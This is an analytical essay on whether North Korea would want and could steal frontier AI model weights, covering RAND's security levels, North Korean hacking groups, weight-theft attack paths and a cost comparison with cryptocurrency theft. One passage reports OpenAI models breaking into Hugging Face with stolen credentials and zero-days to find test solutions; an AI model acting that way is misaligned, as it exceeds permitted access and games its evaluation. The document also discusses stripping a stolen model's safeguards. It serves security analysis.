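# Whether North Korea has the motive and capacity to steal frontier AI model weights

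## What model weights are and who hacks for North Korea

North Korea's government hacks to raise money and to spy. Its hackers steal far more cryptocurrency than any other state's, and they break into foreign arms makers and research institutes to copy designs. In the last few years, people who work on AI security have begun to worry that these hackers might also target the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the files that hold what a model has learned, and those of the most capable models belong to a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as frontier developers. Whether North Korea would want such a file, and whether it could get one, depends first on what the file can be used for.

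### What a thief gets, and what stays behind

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. The software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them in a fixed order with billions of other numbers, called weights, and turns the result back into text, one fragment of a word at a time. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly, using an enormous body of text, until the output becomes useful. The order of the calculation, called the architecture, takes much less space to write down than the weights. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it needs far less computing than training.

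*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are old now, but the gap between training and inference costs is the reason to steal weights, since the developer has already paid for the training. According to RAND, a thief would then need only chips for inference and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

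Anyone with a credit card can use most AI models without stealing them, and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations. But a customer's questions run on the developer's machines, where the developer can log them, refuse them and close the account. Some of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are filters on those machines, so a thief who copied the weights would not get them. Others are trained into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove them with further training. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has noted that misuse of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, is harder to monitor because users can run them on their own or rented computers. Misuse of a stolen model would be harder to monitor for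 the same reason.

Criminals who steal access to a model get something much more perishable. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relays Google's account of "LLMjacking", in which hackers hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before they cut the hackers off. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it has no way to cancel a stolen file. (There is also distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. It copies part of the ability without touching the weights, and RAND counts it among the ways to attack a model.)

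Stealing the file does not give a thief the training data, the methods that produced the model, the staff who developed those methods or the chips they used. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND report, that stolen weights give an adversary a capability it can use at once, while stolen methods give it "the capacity to build frontier AI". Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but not enough to replace a research team. A thief therefore has a single model, which falls behind as newer ones are developed. According to the same study, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and developers were also spending more on computing. Anyone who wanted to stay near the frontier by theft alone would have to keep stealing newer models.

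A poor country still has more reason to steal weights than a training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen recipe is of little use to an actor without the computing, data and engineers to carry it out, though such an actor might sell it to someone better equipped. Using stolen weights requires far fewer resources, but it is harder to say how many and whether North Korea has them.

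### The hackers

Most of North Korea's state hacking goes back, according to the US government, to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. North Korea formed it in 2009 by merging several spying and special-operations bodies. Outside analysts track its hackers under names of their own:

- Lazarus Group is the loosest of these names. The US government blames it for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and for WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that, by RAND's account, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.
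- BlueNoroff, which the US Treasury describes as a part of Lazarus, robs banks and cryptocurrency firms.
- TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for the activity behind the largest cryptocurrency thefts, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.
- Kimsuky collects political intelligence, largely by writing to officials and scholars under the names of people they might trust.
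- Andariel steals military and nuclear technology. US prosecutors say that it paid for some of this by extorting ransoms from American hospitals.

These names overlap and don't correspond exactly to North Korean organisations. Each security company groups intrusions by the evidence it can see, such as shared code, servers or habits, and chooses its own label. Microsoft's Emerald Sleet and Mandiant's APT43 are both roughly the same group as Kimsuky. Reporters often use "Lazarus" for any North Korean hackers. The hackers also share tools, so an intrusion that looks like one group's work may be another's.

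Apart from its hackers, North Korea sends out thousands of IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false or borrowed identities. Often a paid helper in the United States keeps the company's laptop at home, so that the worker appears to log in from there. Most of the wages go to the state. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some of these workers had also copied their employers' source code and held it to ransom. They are relevant to the theft of model weights because their employers give them login credentials, so they do not need to break in.

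Nobody outside North Korea knows what its cyber operations cost. RAND repeats an allegation that they take 10 to 20 percent of the military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million. The figure is old and thinly sourced, as it comes from a 2015 BBC report about a defector, but it suggests a programme that no criminal gang could afford.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments common terms for how strong an attacker is and how strong a defence must be. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and national security officials. The team listed 38 ways to get at weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources. The report defines five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers in the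 category with the same number. The table summarises the definitions, with RAND's own phrases in quotation marks; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them in full. The people, time and money in each row are a rough ceiling for that category.

| Category of attack | Comparable to | RAND's examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, "amateur attempts" | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones running "spray and pray" attacks | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
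| OC2, "professional opportunistic efforts" | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups in "untargeted or lower-priority attacks" | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| OC3, "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | "World-renowned criminal hacker groups", "well-resourced terrorist organizations", "disgruntled employees", industrial spies | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
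| OC4, "standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state help such as legal cover | "Many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups"; many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" of this kind |
| OC5, "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | "The handful of operations most prioritized by the world's most capable nation-states" | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |

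The scale grades operations, not countries, so North Korea has no single category. A skilled group that sends out untargeted phishing emails is running an OC2 operation, whoever employs it. A state hacking group's operations could therefore fall into several categories, depending on how many people and how much money the state puts behind each target. RAND also warns that the category titles are only intuitive examples and that the definitions override them.

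Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and basic staff training. At SL2 the developer keeps weights on servers, never on personal devices, though RAND notes that this level does not try to stop insiders. SL3 guards against them by letting even authorised staff reach the weights only through software designed to make copying hard. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave. This works unusually well for weights because frontier models run to terabytes, which would take a very long time to steal over a slow enough connection. SL5 keeps weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

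The reliability of the upper rows is debatable. RAND's experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about OC4 and OC5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The estimates are averages of opinions gathered in interviews and workshops, and many experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods. The scale works well as a shared vocabulary, but it measures what a particular state can do much less precisely than the dollar figures suggest.

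### What is known to have been stolen

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model's weights leaking permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks came from people to whom the companies had given access, and neither involved a break-in. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

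Two incidents in 2026 came closer to weight theft. In July, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, while the company was testing them on a set of hacking problems. OpenAI says the models inferred that the site might hold the solutions and got in to find them, using stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The breach reflects poorly on the security of places that store weights, but it was not a weight theft.

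The other case is Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It discovered a breach on 6 October, and Greig reports that investigators traced it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, adds that the attackers in some cases reached datasets and "partially created artificial intelligence models". If that is right, the breach probably exposed unfinished weights, most likely from customers' own projects, since Fireworks hosts models and is not a frontier developer. Later that month, someone attacked a cloud provider that Fireworks used and, through it, reached Fireworks' development machines and got at more datasets and "other AI-related data". According to UNN, investigators had not identified that attacker by the time of the report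 in November.

No North Korean attempt to steal model weights appears to be publicly known as of late 2026, whether from a frontier developer or from a company like Fireworks. This is some evidence that none has occurred, because security firms watch North Korean hackers closely and like to publish what they find. It is only limited evidence, though, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts come to light because the money is gone and the ledger is public, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for years.

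## Three views of how much North Korea threatens model weights

Nobody has publicly caught North Korea trying to steal model weights, so people judge the threat from indirect evidence, such as what its hackers have stolen so far, how well AI companies protect their files and what a stolen model would be good for. Some count North Korea among the main threats to weights. Some think its hackers have better things to steal. Others think the hackers could end up with weights, or a way to reach them, without trying to get them.

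Hardly anyone has argued for any of these views about North Korea specifically. Most writing on weight theft is about China and mentions North Korea in passing or not at all. Making the strongest case for each view requires combining general arguments about weights with analysts' writing on North Korean hacking.

### North Korea is a leading threat

1. North Korea's government pays for its weapons partly by stealing over the internet, so robbing a foreign company is normal business for it.
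2. Its hackers have robbed companies that took security seriously, and frontier developers do not yet have defences that would stop a determined state.
3. Other countries already sanction North Korea so heavily that they have little left to threaten it with, so it has less to fear from getting caught than China does.
4. The newest models can do much of the work of hacking. With its own copy of one, North Korea could steal more money, and no developer could watch what it did or cut it off.
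5. Therefore North Korea has a strong motive to steal weights and a fair chance of succeeding, and developers should treat it as one of their most serious opponents.

The closest published argument to this one is *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* (April 2026), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Outsiders had just gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was letting only selected partners use. They got in on the day Anthropic announced it, through someone who worked for a contractor, and guessed where to find the model from the names of Anthropic's earlier ones. They seem to have been hobbyists, and nobody has linked them to North Korea. Recorded Future argues that North Korea would have had a much better reason to do the same.

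That reason is the labour that hacking requires. To rob a cryptocurrency exchange, hackers have to research the staff, pose as fellow developers, steal passwords, move through the network undetected and then launder the proceeds. The Bybit theft took months of work on a single system administrator. Recorded Future thinks that North Korea wants a 20 to 30 percent productivity gain in work like this, and that a good enough model would let a junior hacker perform like a senior one. It gives no basis for the percentage. It also exaggerates in calling North Korea the one state whose "entire foreign currency revenue stream" is theft by hacking, since the country also sells coal and arms.

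The bigger problem is that this is a reason to want to use a model, which hackers can do without stealing its weights. Recorded Future itself writes that any capability comparable to Mythos would do. If so, a hijacked account or a free model might serve the hackers just as well.

The argument for wanting the weights themselves comes from sources that are not mainly about North Korea. RAND says that theft of the weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, expanded on this in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He listed rogue states among those who would use models for harm, and said biological weapons concerned him most. He thought that a stolen model's becoming outdated mattered for economic competition between countries but not much for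 abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), and he does name North Korea. He points out that governments try hard to keep nuclear weapons from rogue states, even though those states would have far smaller arsenals than the United States. He thinks they should do the same with very advanced AI, because anyone who copied it would also get any new weapons it invented. By this argument, a developer should worry about North Korea even if the country would make no money from the theft.

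Aschenbrenner's main fear is China, though, and he mostly uses North Korea as a measure of how bad security is. He wrote that developers could barely fend off amateurs with downloaded hacking tools, let alone claim "North Korea-proof security". He cited Google DeepMind's published scale of security levels from 0 to 4, on which DeepMind put itself at 0. On his reading, a company would need about level 1.5 to stop well-resourced criminals, level 3 to stop "the North Koreas of the world" and level 4 to have a chance against the top efforts of the most capable states. He also thought that stealing a model like GPT-4 would do little harm, and that weights would become worth protecting at great expense only as AI came close to human ability.

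In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, Dean (2025) was slightly less critical of the companies' security. He used RAND's levels but defined them more exactly. A company meets a level only if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its weights within two months. He estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second of the five levels, largely because around 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights, and that Google might be at the third. He also polled security professionals at workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which he took as a sign that defences were far from adequate. In his scenario, China steals the weights in early 2027. His estimates support the claim that a state could steal weights, but they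 don't show that North Korea could, and they are now well over a year old.

The point about retaliation is a common observation about North Korea's bank and cryptocurrency thefts and does not come from writing on AI. It applies to model weights only if the United States would respond to the theft of a frontier model much as it responds to the theft of money, which seems doubtful for a model it regards as a military asset.

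### North Korea is a minor threat to weights

The same record of theft can support the opposite conclusion.

1. North Korea's hackers are busy people with fairly fixed assignments. They steal money, which the state can spend, and secrets about weapons and foreign policy, which it can use.
2. Model weights are hard to turn into money, because few buyers exist and a thief could not openly sell access to the model.
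3. They are also hard to use, because a frontier model needs many expensive accelerators (the chips that AI runs on), which sanctions keep out of North Korea's reach.
4. Free open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, and North Korean hackers already use these and commercial chatbots.
5. A team able to break into a frontier developer could spend the same months robbing an exchange.
6. Therefore North Korea has little reason to go after weights, and developers should worry much more about others.

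Nobody seems to have made this whole argument about North Korea, but much of it follows from asking why anyone would steal weights. A thief who sold access to the public would compete with the developer, which has more chips and lower costs and could release a better model. A thief who wanted to learn how to build such models would learn little from the weights alone. An activist might publish the weights out of belief in open software, but a government would gain little from that and would risk exposure, because a developer can recognise its own model. For instance, the developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious copy. Other developers would tighten their security after such a theft, so the thief might not be able to steal again.

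The remaining motives are to use the model without its safeguards, to obtain an unreleased one, and to sell the weights privately to another government. One informal guess is that a government might pay $100 million or more, which is about a fifteenth of what TraderTraitor took from Bybit. The guess came with the caveat that if free models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen one adds little to what the buyer could download, so the price should be low. There are probably few buyers as well, since only a country racing to build the most advanced AI would have much use for the weights.

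Reports on North Korea's own use of AI fit this picture fairly well. South China Morning Post's *How North Korea's unstoppable hackers are weaponising AI* relays experts' warnings that North Korean hackers commit fraud with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, none of which they had to steal. According to The Indian Express' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks*, the South Korean security firm Genians reported in August 2026 that Kimsuky had gone further and set up software for running AI models on its own machines. The software included Ollama and GPT4All, which anyone can download, and tools that let a model search a collection of documents. Genians thinks the group could use this software to go through stolen material without sending it to an outside company. Nobody has independently verified the findings.

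If Genians is right, the discovery supports both sides of the argument. Kimsuky could get what it wanted from free models, which suggests it had no need to steal weights. But it also wanted a model that no foreign company could monitor, and freedom from monitoring is the main attraction of stolen weights.

A defector's remarks support the argument that North Korea would have difficulty running a large model. *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a 2024 NK Insider article, quotes a programmer in Seoul who graduated from North Korea's Kim Chaek University of Technology before defecting. He thought that North Koreans had the talent to develop generative AI, and that the obstacles would be high-performance hardware, internet access and international exchange. Developing AI takes far more hardware than running a finished model, so his remark is weaker evidence about stolen weights.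 In the same article, an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service said there were signs that North Korea was trying to build its own generative AI. A government that wants its own model but lacks the chips to train one could have more reason to steal one, which counts against this view.

The weakest argument of people who doubt the threat is that free models are close behind the best ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece about rivalry with China, cites estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind American AI. It argues that the real danger is therefore the theft of models that companies use internally and have not released. Those models are further ahead of the best free model than comparisons of public models show. Even a few months' lead could matter a lot to a hacker,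 because software companies can use the newest models to find and fix their own flaws before someone with an older model finds them. North Korea would need to know that such a model existed and where the developer kept it, but a group that can spend months studying one cryptocurrency exchange could probably find that out.

### The danger is indirect

In 2019, hackers who investigators believe worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service began an attack through SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers hid a backdoor in a software update, which 18,000 organisations installed. They then picked a little over 200 of these organisations as targets, including Microsoft and several US government departments, none of which they had needed to break into directly.

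North Korea's hackers already attack software developers in large numbers, and an AI company could be among their victims in much the same way. Put as an argument, the worry is this:

1. North Korea attacks developers in bulk, with fake job interviews, poisoned packages (shared software that infects whoever installs it) and its own undercover IT workers.
2. AI companies and their suppliers use the same packages, recruit from the same pool of engineers and employ remote contractors.
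3. So some of these attacks will probably reach someone with access to an AI company's systems, whether or not anyone in Pyongyang chose that company.
4. Hackers who find that they have valuable access can use it, sell it or pass it to colleagues who know what to do with it.
5. Therefore weights are at some risk from North Korea even if its government has no particular interest in them.

No one appears to have made this whole argument about weights, but security companies have described most of the steps. Recorded Future lists three ways outsiders could reach a model that a company shares with only a few partners: a contractor's employee who misuses real access, an impostor whom the company hires, and a supplier whose software has been tampered with. It considers North Korea the state with the most to gain from using all three. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own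 AI tools* mentions poisoned packages that steal developers' login details, and describes the country's hacking as aimed at "money and secrets alike".

Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) says that the schemes affect nearly every Fortune 500 company. Meyers, of the security firm CrowdStrike, said in an article in the AI Incident Database that his team had found more than 90 fake workers in three months. When companies dismissed them, they often left malware behind or took data with them. In another article in the database, Koo, of the security firm DTEX, says that the workers use one employer's systems to get into those of a third party, often a trusted partner. A frontier AI developer may therefore screen its own staff carefully and still depend on a supplier that does not.

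North Korean hackers have also used an AI job as bait. A CNN story carried by ABC 17 News described a recruitment site they had built to imitate a real one, Lever. One of its fake listings was for a "product manager" working on Claude, Anthropic's model. The hackers may have been targeting people in the AI industry, though the simpler explanation is that many people want such a job and will run whatever code an interviewer sends them. Either way, the applicants' computers would be infected, and some applicants may already work for an AI company.

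Nevo told Rodriguez in 2024 that few organisations would go to the trouble of training good candidates and sending them to work for a target. North Korea's IT workers, who mostly take jobs to earn wages, are likely to be less skilled and less patient than the planted employee he had in mind.

Most of the doubt is about what happens after the hackers get in. An engineer's infected laptop or a contractor's account is usually several steps away from the weights, and the file is so large that it is hard to copy out unnoticed. The hackers would also have to recognise what they had found. Those who run fake job interviews are mostly looking for cryptocurrency wallets, and they might empty one and leave without noticing anything else. If they did notice, they would have to decide that the access was worth keeping or passing on, and outsiders do not know whether North Korea's hacking groups routinely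 hand access to one another for this purpose.

### Five disputed questions

The three positions are not strict alternatives. Someone could think that North Korea has little use for weights and still fear that it will stumble on them. People who hold these views mostly agree about what North Korea has done so far, and they disagree about five matters of fact:

1. Would stolen weights pay better than stolen cryptocurrency? North Korea could sell the weights or use the model to rob more exchanges. If neither would add much to what its hackers already earn, only a military or intelligence motive is left.
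2. Do weights fit what North Korea steals for its weapons programmes? Nevo and Aschenbrenner fear that a rogue state would use a model to build weapons. For North Korea, that depends on whether its spies treat AI models as something like missile designs, or as just another software product.
3. Could its hackers reach the weights of a frontier developer? Those who rank North Korea as a leading threat need a deliberate operation to have a fair chance of success. Those who fear an accident need only some of many untargeted attacks to land close enough to the weights.
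4. Could North Korea run a stolen model and gain from it? The answer depends on how many chips a frontier model needs, how many North Korea can use at home or abroad, and how much better the model is than a free one.
5. Would Russia or China buy stolen weights, or accept them as a gift? If either would, North Korea could profit from a model that it could not run itself. If neither would, the value of the file to North Korea is only what it can do with the model on its own.

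## Whether stolen weights would pay better than stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea's income from hacking is unusually visible because stolen cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers, where several companies trace it. This makes it possible to estimate roughly how much model weights would have to earn to be worth stealing for profit, which is more than the same hackers could make by robbing another exchange in the same time.

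### What the hackers and remote workers earn

Nobody has an exact total for North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, because investigators attribute them based on how the thieves broke in and moved the coins afterwards, and each team sets its own standard of proof. The blockchain security firm CertiK, in its *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), attributed 79 thefts in 2025 to North Korea, worth $2.06 billion together. That was 12 percent of the thefts CertiK counted that year and about 60 percent of the money stolen. About $1.5 billion of North Korea's total came from Bybit, in a theft that the FBI, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), blamed on TraderTraitor.

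The United States and ten allies also track these thefts through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. According to WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025), the team found at least $1.19 billion of thefts in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. TRM Labs, which traces stolen coins, gave a 2024 total of only about $800 million in *The Bybit Hack* (2025), counting just the attacks it could attribute with at least moderate confidence. The monitoring team's 2024 total is almost 50 percent higher, so any yearly figure is best read as a range. The money still clearly matters to the regime, since the monitoring team estimated, according to Protos' *CHART*, that stolen cryptocurrency made up about a third of the foreign currency North Korea earned in 2024.

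North Korea carries out few large cryptocurrency thefts. In *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), TRM Labs traced $577 million to North Korea between January and April, from hacks of two services, Drift and KelpDAO. The two hacks made up 3 percent of all cryptocurrency hacks in that period and 76 percent of the losses. They brought TRM's total for North Korea since 2017 to just over $6 billion.

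The fake remote workers bring in less, but more steadily. The monitoring team put their earnings at $350 million to $800 million in 2024, and IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024* reports that about half of this reportedly reached Pyongyang. The US Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* alleges that two North Korean companies, one in China and one in Russia, employed at least 130 such workers and made at least $88 million in about six years. That is roughly $9,400 per worker per month, close to the $10,000 that bosses allegedly demanded of some of them, but the average is only a rough guide because both totals are minimums.

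### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. That figure is Binance's, while TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) gives $6.7 billion.

Two days later the FBI announced that North Korea's TraderTraitor hackers were responsible. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reports that President Trump told reporters the same day, "We don't know if it's North Korea." Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the accusation a "grave political provocation". IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI named no individuals and did not explain how the hackers got in. But the attribution is probably right, because private analysts suspected TraderTraitor before the FBI's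 announcement and the method closely resembles that of earlier North Korean thefts.

Binance's own account is preliminary and has already changed once. On 30 October the company suspected a single engineer's laptop. Its report of 3 November, which Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises, describes a campaign of almost five months:

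- In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the hackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
- In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job site. After two interviews and a video screening, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. Malware hidden in the test got past Binance's security software.
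- On 20 October, the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June, and it held a digital pass for installing software on Binance's servers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a program on those servers. It reached the service that signs Binance's transactions, which they used to give themselves partial control over one of its wallets.

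The thieves cannot spend part of the haul because it was in dollar tokens, whose issuers can block any wallet that holds them. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the issuers Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft. The total frozen later reached about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the haul. The US Justice Department puts the total at "more than $2.7 billion", and TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* (2026) reports that a court has authorised the department to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that. Freezing the money does not return it to Binance.

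That left about $3.5 billion at large, much of it in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Reuters' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that by 26 November more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain* reports that a further $342 million went through a coinjoin service, which combines many people's coins in one transaction to hide where each came from. Some coins may have passed through THORChain more than once, so the two figures shouldn't simply be added. Researchers told Reuters that the launderers were getting closer to cashing out some of the coins, which suggests that a month after the theft North Korea had turned little of it into money it could spend.

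### Why cryptocurrency suits the regime

A thief who controls a cryptocurrency wallet already has the money and can move it in minutes from anywhere. A buyer does not need to trust him, because anyone can check the ledger to see that the coins exist, and the payment either goes through or fails. The price is public, and thousands of people will trade at it.

North Korea also knows people who can turn the coins into cash. In *New Report Reveals the Alarming Reach of North Korea's Crypto Hackers*, the journalist Paul Kim (2025) relays the monitoring team's description of a nine-step route through decentralized exchanges, mixing services, and brokers based in China, Russia and Cambodia. TRM Labs found that Chinese intermediaries, not the hackers, were doing almost all of the later laundering of the KelpDAO money. Laundering can be fast. According to the cryptocurrency data site Coin360, CertiK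 found that launderers had processed 86 percent of the money from one major theft within a month.

The hackers can also wait to sell stolen cryptocurrency. When TRM Labs wrote about the Drift theft, the stolen ether had not moved since the day the hackers took it, and TRM expected them to spend months or years selling it. Ether may gain or lose value in that time, but a stolen model would almost certainly lose value because developers keep releasing better ones.

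The weak point of stolen cryptocurrency is that it can be frozen, and North Korean hackers have been careless about this. After robbing KelpDAO, they left about $75 million on a network whose administrators used emergency powers to freeze it. The hackers still got away with about $217 million.

### Who would pay for a stolen model

A thief with stolen model weights has no such route and would have to find a buyer. The first candidate is the company they were stolen from.

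North Koreans have already used stolen source code for extortion. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that fake remote workers held code to ransom after their employers discovered them, and that some published it. The US Department of Justice describes the same practice in its case against 14 North Koreans. When one employer refused to pay, the worker published its proprietary information, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in damages. A threat to publish stolen weights would therefore be credible.

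A ransom would have to be very large to interest a team that can rob cryptocurrency exchanges, and a frontier developer would have good reasons to refuse. The thief could keep a copy of the weights and demand more money later. An American company would also risk breaking sanctions by paying North Korea, and would have to explain to its own government why it had helped fund a nuclear weapons programme. Publication would do the developer limited harm, because no large competitor could openly sell the stolen model and the developer would probably replace it within a year. A developer would have the strongest reason to pay if it thought the model too dangerous to release. It might pay to delay publication while software makers fixed the flaws the model could find, but it would have to trust the thief not to release the weights early.

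A ransom demand would also reveal the theft. The developer would close off the thieves' access, warn others and search widely for copies of its model, which would make a secret sale to anyone else much harder.

The thief could next try selling to criminals. Some of them already resell hijacked access to AI models, but that business works because the victim pays for the computing. Someone who bought the weights would need enough accelerators to run them. RAND estimates that a criminal syndicate spends at most roughly $1 million on an operation, so raising $100 million would take 100 buyers who each spent that much. The thief could sell the same file to all of them, which is impossible with a stolen coin, but each buyer could also resell it, and someone would probably publish the model long before the hundredth sale. Buyers would also want proof that the file was what the seller claimed. He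 could let them put questions to the model first, but only if he could run it himself.

Instead of selling the file, the thief could charge people to use the model, which would attract customers by answering any request. To take in $100 million a year, the service would need more than 400,000 subscribers at $20 a month, or about 42,000 at $200 a month. A business of that size would be hard to hide from the police or from the developer, which could check whether the answers came from its own model. The thief would also have to pay for chips, and customers who want a model without safeguards can already get one by modifying a free model. North Korea's remote workers made several times $100 million in 2024 from ordinary programming jobs.

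This leaves two ways the weights could be worth more than stolen cryptocurrency. A government might buy them, or North Korea might use the model to rob more exchanges. Whether either is realistic depends on separate questions about buyers and chips.

### The comparison in numbers

The informal guess that a government might pay $100 million is generous for the other customers, so it is a useful upper figure for them. That is about 7 percent of the Bybit haul, 1.6 percent of the Binance haul, and under 3 percent of the $3.5 billion from Binance that nobody froze.

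These percentages compare one success with another. A planner would also care about how often each kind of attempt fails and how long it takes:

Expected return per month = chance of success × price × share kept ÷ months of work

A theft of weights succeeds only if the thieves get the file out and find someone who pays for it. For cryptocurrency, the price is the value of what they steal. The share kept is what remains after freezes, launderers' fees and other losses. If the two operations need teams of the same size, the number of people does not affect the comparison.

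Some of these values are based on evidence. Five months is a reasonable figure for both kinds of operation, since the Binance theft took almost that long and, in the Drift case, people working for North Korea met employees in person over months. For cryptocurrency, 50 percent is a fair share to keep, because 55 percent of the stolen Binance funds escaped freezing and the launderers will take an unknown cut. The 90 percent share assumed for weights is generous.

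The chance of success is mostly guesswork. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, which would put the success rate at 1 in 58. Most of those 57 probably took much less work than the successful attack, so a careful campaign should have a better chance. Nobody has any record of attempts to steal weights. The starting case below assumes a 10 percent chance of success for both kinds of theft, a cryptocurrency haul as large as the one from Bybit, and a sale of the weights for $100 million. Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions listed in it.

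| Assumptions | Cryptocurrency, per month | Weights, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $15 million | $1.8 million |
| Haul as big as Binance's ($6.34 billion) | $63 million | $1.8 million |
| Haul as big as KelpDAO's ($292 million) | $2.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Thief finds a buyer for the weights only one time in three | $15 million | $0.6 million |
| Chance of robbing an exchange falls to 2 percent | $3 million | $1.8 million |
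| Chance of robbing an exchange falls to 2 percent, and weights sell for $200 million | $3 million | $3.6 million |
| Weights sell for $1 billion | $15 million | $18 million |

In the starting case, stealing cryptocurrency pays about eight times as much as stealing weights. For a single change to reverse that, the weights would have to sell for more than about $830 million, or stealing and selling them would have to succeed more than 83 percent of the time. But weights would pay slightly more if two moderate changes happened together, with exchanges becoming much harder to rob and a buyer paying twice the guessed price.

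The comparison depends most on the size of the cryptocurrency theft that the team would otherwise carry out. A team able to get into a frontier developer would probably be one of the few that steal the largest sums, so its alternative would be another theft like KelpDAO or Bybit. A $100 million sale of weights looks excellent next to the 78 thefts other than Bybit in CertiK's 2025 figures, which averaged only about $7 million each, but few of the people behind those thefts could get into a frontier developer.

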